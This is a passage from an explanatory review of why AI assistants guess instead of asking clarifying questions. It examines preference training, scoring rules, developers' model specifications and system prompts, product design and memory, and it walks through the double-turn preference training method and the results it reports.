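In the AmbigQA test, models could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones somewhat better than chance, yet they almost never asked for clarification. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because preference training rewards complete answers more than replies that leave the conversation unfinished.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "convert 5 gallons to litres", and a judge compares the replies "18.9 litres" and "US or imperial gallons?" The judge can assess the answer immediately, but the value of the question depends on the user's reply and the better answer that might follow, which the judge has to imagine. Zhang and colleagues argue that this difficulty could bias judges towards "complete but presumptuous answers".

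The bias could arise even if the judges were patient and thoughtful. To a judge who typed the request and meant US gallons, 18.9 litres is correct and a clarifying question only causes delay. If four in five judges mean US gallons, the guess wins 80% of comparisons, even if every judge who means imperial gallons votes for the question. Votes also don't measure how much harm a wrong answer does. In the weedkiller example, asking was worth 0.90 and a bare guess was worth 0, but the guess would still get 80% of the votes.

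A reward model turns these votes into scores. In the standard method, the gap between two scores gives the predicted chance that a judge prefers the first reply:

P(answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_answer − r_question)),

where r is the score of each reply. If judges choose the answer 80% of the time, the fitted gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 in favour of the answer.

Training can then exaggerate the judges' preference. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour, and a constant called β sets how strong this penalty is. DPO has the same penalty built into its formula. Let a be the share of judges who prefer the answer. If the model can only give that answer or ask that question, and training runs until nothing more can be gained, the odds of answering become

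starting odds × (a / (1 − a))^(1/β).

Suppose a model asks a clarifying question half the time, 55% of judges prefer the answer, and β is 0.1, a common setting. The odds of answering rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the model asks only 12% of the time. If 80% of judges prefer the answer, the model almost never asks. Real training stops short of this limit, and real models choose among far more than two replies. But the formula shows how a slight preference among judges could remove most of a behaviour.

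If 55% of judges preferred the question instead, the same training would raise the rate of asking from 50% to 88%. So the theory depends on whether judges prefer a question or a guess when a request really is ambiguous, and on whether models ask less after training on those preferences.

Zhang and colleagues present this explanation as speculation. The one single-turn reward model they tried ranked questions against other questions, so it couldn't show whether judges prefer answers over clarifying questions. Su and Cardie similarly suggest that training rewards replies people rate as helpful and gives models no reason to mention ambiguity. But they tested finished models, so their results can't show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

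### People and models in the same conversations

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing this. It compared people with models, then measured models at different stages of training. (Shaikh also led the later Rifts study.) The conversations came from three settings in which one participant acts as an expert: trained crowdworkers giving emotional support, teachers giving English lessons in a chatroom, and one crowdworker trying to persuade another to donate to charity.

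The researchers took 100 conversations from each setting. For each of the expert's turns, they gave a model the conversation up to that point, told it to play a role such as a therapist, and had it write the next message. Each new turn began from what the people had really said, so the model's earlier mistakes didn't carry over. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that nobody ever answered the model's questions.

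GPT-4 then sorted the messages into clarifications, follow-up questions, acknowledgments and everything else. The paper mentions that putting "O.K." in front of a question helps tell a clarification from a follow-up. "O.K., do you mean Tuesday?" sounds odd, so the question is probably a clarification. A message counted as an acknowledgment only if it did nothing else.

The table gives the share of expert turns, in per cent, that contained each act.

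| Setting | Follow-ups: people | Follow-ups: GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgments: people | Acknowledgments: GPT-3.5 | Clarifications: people | Clarifications: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 3.05 | 0.0 |
| Teaching | 12.0 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The paper reports that models produced 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people. (A plain average of the nine reductions in this table is about 73%.) The gap is large either way, but it varies a lot between settings. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions roughly as often as the English teachers did, but far less often than the people giving emotional support.

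People rarely clarified either. They did so in about one turn in 33 when giving emotional support, one in 27 when teaching and almost never when persuading. The 77.5% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of needed clarifying questions that models fail to ask. The researchers also read 160 cases in which a person had used a grounding act and the model hadn't. The model most often left out an empathetic acknowledgment (44%) or a follow-up question (39%). Clarifications that checked the listener's understanding made up 9% of the omissions, and those that resolved a specific ambiguity made up 8%.

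Some of those omissions look like the failure Zhang and colleagues describe. In one lesson, a student says that she is the leader of her class, something like a president or mayor. The teacher asks whether she means a head girl, the British term for a senior pupil who represents the school. GPT-3.5 instead congratulates her on the responsibility. The reply isn't wrong, but it doesn't resolve the teacher's uncertainty about the word.

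The timing of the acts differed too. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, because an assistant that asked at every turn would have a high rate of grounding acts but still be irritating. For GPT-3.5, kappa averaged about 0.11 for follow-ups, 0.11 for acknowledgments and almost exactly 0 for clarifications. For comparison with people, the researchers gave 50 of the emotional-support conversations to pairs of therapists or counsellors, who each wrote the next message independently. Their kappas were 0.36 for follow-ups, 0.29 for acknowledgments and 0.48 for clarifications. The last figure rests on only four clarifications in 100 messages, so it is very rough.

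These comparisons show that people and GPT-3.5 differ, but preference training is only one of many possible reasons. GPT-3.5-instruct, an older-style OpenAI model, gives a slight hint about the cause. It asked follow-ups in 29% of emotional-support turns, about as often as people, while the chat version of GPT-3.5 did so in 11% and GPT-4 in 12%. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained these models to show why they differ. The three models also asked for clarification at nearly the same rates, 0.1%, 0% and 0.4% respectively.

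### Before and after preference training

To examine the training stages separately, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model themselves. They started with Mistral 7B, a small pretrained model, and fine-tuned it on a large set of synthetic conversations called UltraChat, saving ten versions along the way. They chose the version whose grounding acts agreed best with people's, trained it further with DPO on a preference dataset called UltraFeedback, and saved another ten versions. Each version wrote replies for the emotional-support conversations.

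During SFT, agreement with people, measured by kappa, showed no consistent trend. During DPO, it fell as training went on. The correlation between training steps and kappa was −0.78 for clarifications, −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.89 for acknowledgments. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that SFT doesn't improve grounding and that preference training weakens it.

They also tested the Archangel models, which other researchers had released for comparing training methods. These were versions of Llama 7B, and their preference data came from people: Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, votes on Reddit comments, and ratings by volunteers from the OpenAssistant project. One version used DPO and another used PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm traditionally used in RLHF to train a model against a reward model.

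The next table shows how each model behaved in the emotional-support conversations. The last column is agreement with people about where to clarify.

| Model | Follow-ups | Acknowledgments | Clarifications | Kappa for clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral after SFT | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.47% | 0.12 |
| Mistral after SFT and DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.93% | 0.10 |
| Llama, pretrained | 15.6% | 15.3% | 3.01% | 0.14 |
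| Llama after SFT | 15.2% | 16.7% | 2.24% | 0.14 |
| Llama after SFT and DPO | 11.2% | 16.1% | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| Llama after SFT and PPO | 12.1% | 14.1% | 2.58% | 0.07 |

The clarification rates don't match the theory's prediction. Mistral clarified about twice as often after DPO, and Llama clarified slightly more often after PPO. Only Llama's DPO version clarified less than the SFT version, and the difference was small. Llama's largest drop, from 3.01% to 2.24%, came during SFT, before any preference training. The paper reports that PPO lowered the rate of grounding acts by 7% on average, but that average includes a 15% rise in clarifications.

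All of these differences are tiny in absolute terms. The published percentages fit a total of about 855 expert turns, which would mean that Mistral clarified about four times after SFT and eight times after DPO, while the people clarified about 26 times. Judging by the kappas, each version of Mistral clarified at the same point as a person only about twice. Llama's drop in agreement is also only about two matches. A couple of mislabelled messages could erase either result, and GPT-4's labels for clarifications in this setting had an F1 accuracy score of 0.75 (1 is perfect) in a check with only five examples.

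The correlation of −0.78 has the same weakness, since each of the ten kappas used to calculate it depends on very few clarifications. All ten versions also came from one training run, so they aren't independent. Because the researchers started DPO from the SFT version with the best agreement, some of that version's lead was probably luck, and a drop after it would be unsurprising. But this wouldn't explain a steady decline across the later versions.

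The follow-up column is better evidence for the theory. Most rows involve well over a hundred questions per model, and preference training lowered the rate in all three comparisons, by 20% for Mistral, 26% for Llama with DPO and 20% for Llama with PPO. Many follow-ups only keep a conversation going, but some would ordinarily count as clarifying questions because they ask for something the supporter needs to know before giving advice. One person in the data says friends are upset about her leaving for a new job, and the supporter asks whether she is happy about the job. GPT-3.5 offered sympathy and reassurance instead.

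Even so, a fall of a fifth or a quarter is much smaller than the gap between Mistral and people. Mistral clarified in only 0.47% of turns before any preference training, compared with 3.05% for people, so DPO can't have caused that gap. ChatGPT wrote the assistant's side of the UltraChat conversations, and Mistral may have learned from them a habit that ChatGPT learned from its own preference training, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

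The fall in agreement with people may also have a cause other than the preferences themselves. Any long stretch of training on short, self-contained requests might make a model worse at playing a therapist in a long conversation, and agreement would then fall whatever the judges thought of questions. The experiment had no comparison run to separate these explanations. For example, the researchers could have swapped the preferred and rejected labels wherever only one of the two replies asked a question. If questions then returned, that would be strong evidence that the original labels had removed them.

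### What judges prefer

The theory also includes a claim about the preference data, and this claim is easier to check because much of the data is public. Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for replies containing a question of any kind and found that 13.77% of the preferred replies had one, compared with 18.35% of the rejected replies. So a reply that contained a question was preferred about 43% of the time. With tens of thousands of replies on each side, chance can't explain the difference.

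The count has limits. It includes closing lines such as "Is there anything else you'd like to know?", rhetorical questions, and quiz questions that the user had requested. It also doesn't separate unclear requests from clear ones, where a judge is right to mark down a needless question. If most requests in the dataset are clear, the count could come out this way even if the judge always rewarded questions that were needed.

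UltraFeedback's ratings also came from an AI judge, GPT-4. The mechanism could still apply, because GPT-4 also rated replies before the conversation had continued. But using an AI judge weakens the usual explanation that busy human raters don't want to imagine the rest of a conversation. Shaikh and colleagues suggest a version that would apply to both human and AI judges. In a single exchange, judges who aren't experts tend to agree that an answer should be accurate, relevant and clear, so replies that address the request immediately get high ratings.

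In a broader check, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined what preference data teaches, using several datasets that people labelled and without deciding in advance what to look for. The researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one reply's numbers from the other's in each pair. On these differences they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complicated data into a few recurring components. It learned 32 components for each dataset, of which about four were active in a typical pair. GPT-5 read examples and described each component in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimated how much each component changed a reply's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

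Several components concern questions. The table lists the change in win rate for a reply with the feature described.

| Dataset | Who judged | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | Answering |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Asks for clarification instead of giving information | +3 | Asking |
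| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Asks for clarification when the request is unclear | 0 | Neither |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Gives concise, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 | Answering |
| Reddit | Reddit users | Doesn't ask follow-up questions | −9 | Asking |
| PRISM | Paid participants | Asks a follow-up question | −5 | Answering |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website | Answers immediately without asking | −3 | Asking |
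| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a website | Asks, or gives context or caveats, before answering | −4 | Answering |
| Tulu | Mostly AI models | Asks when information is missing | +4 | Asking |

Movva and colleagues describe HH-RLHF as showing a consistent dislike of uncertainty and clarifying questions. They warn that a model trained on it might learn to avoid any uncertainty rather than to help where it can. Zhang and colleagues suspect the same mechanism, and the +7 supports it. An earlier abstract of the project, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, also identifies a dislike of follow-up questions as a possible source of bad behaviour. But "consistent" seems too strong, because other components in the same dataset show the opposite effect or none.

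The HH-RLHF judges may have cared about the quality of the question. Replies did 6 points better if they included specific details such as targeted questions, concrete suggestions or resources, and 4 points better if they avoided generic "tell me more" questions. That would make sense, since a vague question takes as much effort to answer and improves the final reply less. But the effects are small, and only 15 of the 24 components in this dataset had a statistically reliable effect, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any one of them.

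The 31-point effect on Reddit is much weaker evidence than it looks. The replies are comments written by people, many of them on advice forums, and the component combines being concise, being direct and not asking questions. Concision or directness alone might account for much of the effect. In the same dataset, replies that asked follow-up questions did better.

Training could turn even a 7-point effect into a large change in how often a model asks. If the effect applies evenly, direct advice beats a clarifying question about 53.5 times in 100. By the formula given earlier, with β at 0.1, training would then reduce asking from half of replies to about a fifth. But Tulu's 4-point preference for asking would raise it from half to 69%. Developers often mix such datasets, so the result would depend on the mixture. The calculation also assumes that models learn about questions in particular from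 these judgments. Movva and colleagues point out that their effects are correlations, though a model can learn from a correlation as easily as from a cause.

Two choices in the study limit what it can show about ambiguous requests. First, the analysis uses only the replies, because including the request hadn't improved the predictions, so a needless question and an essential one can fall into the same component. Second, the researchers tried to remove requests with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. This would probably have excluded the gallons request and AmbigQA's trivia too, although most of the precise measurements of how often assistants guess come from questions of that kind.

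A preference dataset can also fail to teach anything directly about asking questions, because judges can't prefer a question that neither reply asks. None of the 31 components that Movva and colleagues describe for Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about people's values, mentions asking the user anything. The researchers who collected it had one model write four replies that expressed different values, so the replies differed mainly in what they recommended. Training on such data could still reduce asking indirectly, by rewarding concrete suggestions. In Community Alignment, replies that answered directly with practical suggestions did 36 points better than replies that turned the request into an ethical or philosophical discussion.

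### The experiment nobody has published

A fairly simple experiment could test the first half of the theory. For each ambiguous question in AmbigQA, and for each of its reworded versions, a researcher could write a good direct answer and a good clarifying question, then score both with a current reward model. A sensible reward model would score the answer higher when the wording is clear, and give the clarifying question a better score when the wording is ambiguous and no reading is clearly the most likely. If it penalised the clarifying question as much in both cases, that would support this half of the theory. The researcher could also include a reply that lists every answer, because a judge who prefers that to a clarifying question may well be right.

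The second half requires training two copies of the same model, one on judgments made before the user replied and the other on judgments made after the resulting answer. The requests, candidate replies and amount of training would be the same for both, so any difference in how often they asked clarifying questions would have to come from the timing of the judgments. No laboratory appears to have published a controlled test like this on a current assistant. The companies that train the most widely used assistants keep their preference data and reward models private, so outsiders can't run the test on those systems.

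The most relevant recent evidence is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a developer trained its model to ask fewer questions. The model had been trained partly on tasks that required follow-up questions, and it began to ask unnecessary ones in other conversations. The developer added two penalties to the model's reward, one for unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and one for withholding content, including "clarifying instead of answering". Both follow-ups and clarifications became less common.

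This supports the claim, in a much newer model than Mistral 7B, that a reward that penalizes questions will eliminate them. It is weak evidence about ordinary preference judgments, because Beam's developers chose the penalties to get this outcome. Ordinary judgments would have the same effect on useful questions only if judges marked questions down even when the request was unclear. The public data shows that some judges prefer replies without questions, but not whether they still do when a question is needed.

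## What else could make assistants answer first?

The evidence that assistants learned to guess from preference training is incomplete, and several other causes could produce the same habit. Most of these could also operate alongside preference training, so evidence for one of them is useful only if preference training would not predict it too.

### Scoring that gives a question no credit

Many benchmarks compare a model's reply with an answer key and award 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else. Developers also train models on scores like this. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a model attempts maths or coding problems, a program marks the results, and training makes successful replies more likely. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) observes that most benchmarks and training pipelines treat question answering as a single exchange and ignore whether asking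 a clarifying question could have improved the answer.

Under a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess that is right with probability p scores p on average, and a clarifying question scores 0. Guessing therefore scores higher even if p is 0.01. This is true even if every judge would prefer the question, whereas in preference training a question scores lower only if judges like it less than the answer.

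Zhao and colleagues designed a training method that does reward asking questions, and its scoring rule shows how much depends on having another turn. They take an exam or maths problem and remove details needed to answer it. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. A second model, which has the list of missing details, plays the user and awards the points.

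| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any turn before the last | Answers | −2.0 |
| Any turn before the last | Asks, but about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Any turn before the last | Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Any turn before the last | Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last turn | Still asks | −2.0 |

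Penalizing a question on the last turn makes sense because the model has to answer eventually. But a one-shot test has only one turn, so any question comes on the last turn. Under the last-turn rule, a question scores −2, while a guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is never below −1. Even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores higher than a question that would have earned 1.0 if another turn remained. The usual 1-or-0 rule is milder because it gives a question and a wrong answer the same score.

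Zhao and colleagues train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several replies to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose that under the 1-or-0 rule a model writes eight replies: two right answers, five wrong ones and a question. The average score is 0.25. The right answers are 0.75 above it and everything else is 0.25 below, so training makes the question less likely, just as it does the wrong answers. If none of the eight replies is a question, training has no question to make less likely. That is probably the normal case with a clearly worded maths problem, where a question would be pointless anyway. For this training to affect ordinary chat, the model would have to generalise from thousands of problems in which answering immediately was rewarded. That is plausible, but it can't be inferred from the scores alone.

 

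If scoring makes assistants answer first, models that have had more of this training should ask fewer questions, whatever human judges think of questions. One pair of models in RegretBench showed the opposite pattern. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, asked roughly four questions per conversation, while K2-V2 asked almost none. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, because the two models may differ in other ways.

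Scoring should also discourage a model from giving both answers, because a program that expects one number may well reject "18.9 or 22.7", whereas a person comparing replies might like that one best. Su and Cardie's labels don't separate such replies from guesses, so their data can't test this. The results from the medical exam that Handler and colleagues altered fit the scoring explanation better. Models often picked a wrong option after the right one had been removed, and exam questions are the kind that answer keys reward models for attempting.

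Large-scale training on checkable answers may have reinforced the habit of guessing, but it can't have started it. OpenAI reported in 2022 that ChatGPT usually guessed what users meant, and developers took up this training only from about 2024.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the default behaviours in the first version, from May 2024, which include "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". In the version of 12 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", and told the assistant to ask "as appropriate" to avoid such mistakes. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the instruction to state assumptions and ask questions was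 a guideline, the weakest level of authority, which context can override.

In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as the rule (s − p)(1 + L) > c does. The assistant should also look for a missing detail in the context, in files or on the web before asking the user. Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and say what further information would help.

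| Request | Reply that OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may mean another Rochester |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, or cover them all |
| The same, from a known fan of the San Francisco Giants | Give the San Francisco roster |
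| Translate Python into JavaScript and output only code | Pick a runtime environment and name it in a comment |
| What is the pill in this blurry photo for? | Ask for the name of the medication |

OpenAI marks "Do you mean Rochester, New York, or Rochester, Minnesota?" as a violation. With the Giants, guessing without any context is the violation.

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new guidance is that a model given an unclear request should cover every possibility if it can, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. He considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

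These instructions can't have started the habit either, since ChatGPT was guessing 18 months before the first version. They also don't call for guessing everywhere. Yet GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 0.3% of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, which include cases much like the Giants, such as the two footballers named Clay Matthews. OpenAI acknowledges in the October 2025 version that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

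A written instruction can also work through preference training. OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the Spec, and a judge who applied it would prefer the Rochester answer over the clarifying question. That judge might have thought carefully about what the user would do next and decided that a correction would take the user little effort. So even if judges rate clarifying questions lower, that alone wouldn't show that they fail to look ahead.

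Anthropic's instruction for ordinary chat is more direct. Its *System prompts* reproduces the text that Claude receives at the start of each conversation on the company's website and mobile apps. The October 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tell Claude to address a query, "even if ambiguous, before asking for clarification", and to avoid asking more than one question per reply. *Claude Opus 4.7*, a comparison of successive prompts, shows almost the same sentence in the April 2026 version. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the published prompts omit the descriptions of Claude's tools, which Claude also receives.

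If this explanation is right, the same model should ask fewer clarifying questions in Anthropic's app than through the API (the interface other programs use to access the model), where the published prompts don't apply. Researchers usually test models through the API. If Su and Cardie did too, their Claude models, which asked about fewer than 5% of ambiguous questions, never received the sentence, so something else must have caused most of the guessing. Anyone with API access could measure the sentence's effect by sending Claude the same ambiguous requests with and without it.

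### Products that ask first

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's deep research and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents as examples of products that ask questions before they start work. This difference from ordinary chat makes sense if a wrong guess wastes more of the user's time in these products. When users can correct mistakes, asking is worthwhile if the chance of misreading the request, 1 − p, exceeds c/k, where c is the trouble of answering a question and k is the trouble of correcting a mistake.

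A developer could sensibly make one product ask first and another answer first, even if both run on the same model, because a wrong guess wastes more time in some products than in others. Suppose, using invented figures, that answering a question about a research report takes the user one minute, and that reading the wrong report and ordering another takes 20. Asking saves time on average if the assistant has more than a 5% chance of misreading the request. For a one-line chat reply, answering the question might take 15 seconds and correcting a wrong reply 20, so asking saves time only if that chance is above 75%.

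A long task isn't enough to make a model ask clarifying questions. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested often went ahead even after detecting that a query was missing information. Developers have to build clarifying questions into the product, and those who do so for research reports could do more of it in ordinary chat.

OpenAI's product announcements suggest that it prefers conversations with fewer turns. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 as delivering what the user asked for "with less back and forth". That model can show its plan at the start, so that the user can redirect it while it works. This gives users some of the benefit of a question without making them wait, but only if they read the plan. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, because it had observed that users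 preferred faster responses. That preference was about waiting, and users may feel differently about a useful question.

If product design matters, the same model should ask clarifying questions at very different rates in different products without retraining. The AskALCF help desk is some evidence for this because its developers got Claude Opus 4.8 to ask less by changing the system around the model.

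### What the assistant already knows about the user

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may not need to ask. In the Giants example, suppose the best guess without any history is right half the time, and asking always settles which team the user means but carries a penalty of 0.1. At L = 0, asking improves the expected result by 0.5, which is well above the penalty. If the assistant remembers that the user follows the San Francisco team, p might rise to 0.95. Asking would then improve the expected result by only 0.05, which is less than the penalty, so guessing is better.

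Higher stakes can reverse this. Even a known fan might be buying tickets for a niece who prefers American football. If the assistant is about to buy the tickets and L is 4, the improvement is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so it should ask.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, considers this the most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents. Mowshowitz reports that the model should not overgeneralise from a user's history or let it override the details of a request, and should use it silently or naturally where possible.

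Silent use can keep the user from noticing and correcting a wrong guess. A roster headed "San Francisco Giants" shows which team the assistant assumed, but a restaurant recommendation may not reveal that it assumes the user still follows last year's diet.

If assistants answer first because they remember the user, a new user should get more clarifying questions than a familiar one who types the same words. Memory can't explain the low rates of clarifying questions in the AmbigQA test, where the assistant had no personal history to draw on. Those rates may also be a poor guide to what a long-standing user needs, because the assistant could guess much better for that user.

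### How the explanations fit the evidence

The table compares each explanation with four observations about assistants.

| Explanation | ChatGPT already guessed in 2022 | Models judge questions ambiguous but still answer | Models ask more when told to | Developers' models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Fits | Fits | Fits, if training changed only the default | Fits, if the data differ |
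| Training on checkable answers | Came too late | Fits | Fits, if training changed only the default | Fits, if the amounts differ |
| Written instructions | The published ones came too late | Fits | Fits well | Fits poorly |
| Product design | Fits | Fits | Fits well | Fits, if priorities differ |
| Memory | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it |

The gap between judging that a request is ambiguous and asking about it does little to help us choose between the explanations, because nearly all of them concern what a model does after it notices an ambiguity. Some guessing probably happens simply because the model didn't notice the ambiguity, as seems to have been the case in many of the office tasks.

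Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 both asked far more often when the prompt invited questions, so they were still able to ask after training. This rules out only the training explanations in which models lose that ability.

Differences between companies' models are harder to attribute to published instructions, because OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their chat models to try answering first in most cases. Claude Opus 4.8 still asked clarifying questions about twice as often as GPT-5.6 on the supercomputer help desk. Both models were doing the same job for the same developers, so most of that difference probably comes from how the companies trained them.

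## How does judging a question by the next turn change what a model learns?

Zhang and colleagues suspect that assistants guess because judges evaluate a clarifying question before anyone has answered it. So in their method, the judge chooses only after the user has replied to the question and the model has answered. They call the result a double-turn preference, as opposed to the usual single-turn preference.

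On a conference poster, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with three users who ask who the highest-paid football player is. Two mean soccer and one means American football. The assistant could name Cristiano Ronaldo or the quarterback Joe Burrow, ask which sport the user means, or ask which time period. If the users judge these replies immediately, two choose Ronaldo, one chooses Burrow and nobody chooses a question, so Ronaldo wins. If they judge after the next turn, the question about the sport satisfies all three. The question about the time period satisfies only the two soccer fans, because the reply "currently" leads the model to name Ronaldo again, so judging later also separates useful questions from useless ones.

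### The method step by step

Collecting thousands of these judgments from people would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues simulated the users. For each query in the training data, the method works as follows.

1. A model that has already learned to ask clarifying questions writes six of them. One is its most likely question, and the other five are random samples.
2. A second model writes one direct answer, the one it considers most likely.
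3. The method creates one simulated user for each correct answer listed in the dataset.
4. A simulator reads the query, a candidate question and the answer that the user wants, then writes the user's reply. It does this for every user and every question.
5. An answering model reads the query, the question and the reply, then gives a final answer.
6. Each question scores the share of users who got exactly the answer they expected. The direct answer is the same for everybody, so it scores the share of users who wanted that answer.
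7. The method ranks the candidates by score. If a question ties with the direct answer, the direct answer ranks higher because it saves the user a turn.
8. DPO trains the model on pairs of candidates, with the higher-ranked one as the preferred reply.

The seven candidates, six questions and one direct answer, make 21 possible pairs. Fifteen of those compare two questions, so most pairs are about which question to ask. The other six compare a question with the direct answer. The researchers left out the direct answer for models that must always ask.

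### Ten users and two gallons

Suppose ten people type "convert 5 gallons to litres", and six mean US gallons while four mean imperial. The direct answer "18.9 litres" satisfies six of them and scores 0.6. If the assistant asks which gallon they mean and then gives the right figure 90% of the time, it satisfies nine on average and scores 0.9, so the question becomes the preferred reply.

If the same ten people judged the two replies immediately, the six who mean US gallons would vote for the reply with the figure, and the clarifying question would lose 6–4 at best. By the earlier formula, with β at 0.1, training on that vote would take a model from asking half the time to asking less than 2% of the time.

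The double-turn scores don't count the user's effort in answering a question. A question that satisfies 61 users in 100 therefore scores higher than an answer that satisfies 60. This is the rule (s − p)(1 + L) > c with L and c set to zero. The tie-break matters only when the two scores are equal. A developer who wanted fewer questions could subtract a fixed amount, such as 0.1, from every question's score.

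The real method also couldn't account for the six-to-four split, because its data lists the correct answers but not how often people want each one. Every answer gets one simulated user, so "18.9 litres" would score 0.5. That makes no difference here, but it would if 19 people in 20 meant US gallons. The direct answer would then satisfy 95% of real users and the question only 90%, yet the method would still compare 0.5 with 0.9 and train the model to ask. One of the paper's examples, a query about how many Starbucks there are around the world, has this problem. The four simulated users want the number at the end of 2004, 2016, 2017 and 2018, but almost everyone who typed that query would want the latest figure.

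### The DPO loss

DPO trains a model by lowering a number called the loss, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. For one pair of replies it is

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(r_p | h) / π_ref(r_p | h)] − β log [π_θ(r_r | h) / π_ref(r_r | h)] ).

L here is the training loss, not the harm of a wrong answer. h is the conversation so far, r_p is the preferred reply and r_r is the rejected one. π_θ(r | h) is the probability that the model being trained writes reply r, and π_ref(r | h) is the same probability for a frozen copy made before this training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a reply has become. As before, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a difference into a predicted chance that a judge would choose r_p. The minus sign makes the loss small when that chance is high. Zhang and colleagues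 print the formula without the minus sign, which is surely a slip, because minimising that version would teach the model to write the rejected replies.

At the start of training both fractions equal 1, so the predicted chance is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the gallon question and halves that of "18.9 litres". With β at 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used, the difference is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½), or about 0.14. The predicted chance rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63.

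Single-turn and double-turn preferences use the same loss and differ only in which reply is used as r_p, the preferred reply. The loss doesn't include how much better that reply scored, so a pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 has the same effect as one with 0.61 and 0.60. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) also note in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that the method gives only a binary signal.

### When the models always asked

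Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three small models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They used the pretrained versions because the chat versions had already trained on the dataset that the test questions came from. The pretrained models had never had ordinary preference training and had no habit of guessing for the new method to undo. The experiment can therefore show whether double-turn preferences teach a model to ask useful questions, but not whether they would stop an assistant like ChatGPT from guessing.

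The models first learned to ask through supervised fine-tuning on 8,800 clarifying questions written by GPT-4. For each one, GPT-4 received a query with several possible answers and wrote a question to tell them apart. For "where were the olympic games held in greece", with the answers Olympia and Athens, it asked whether the user meant the ancient or the modern Games. Half of the questions were based on answers that AmbigQA's workers had found, and half on answers sampled from Llama 2.

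The test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, with GPT-4 simulating the users. A smaller simulator was used during training, partly so that the models wouldn't adapt too closely to one simulator. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers that it gave. A model that asks a clarifying question gives each user one answer, which counts only if it is right for that user, so its F1 is roughly the percentage of users who got the answer they wanted. All the models that ask pass the user's reply to the same answering model, so differences between their scores come from their questions.

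| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on direct answers, never asks | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT on questions, always asks | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, then DPO with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
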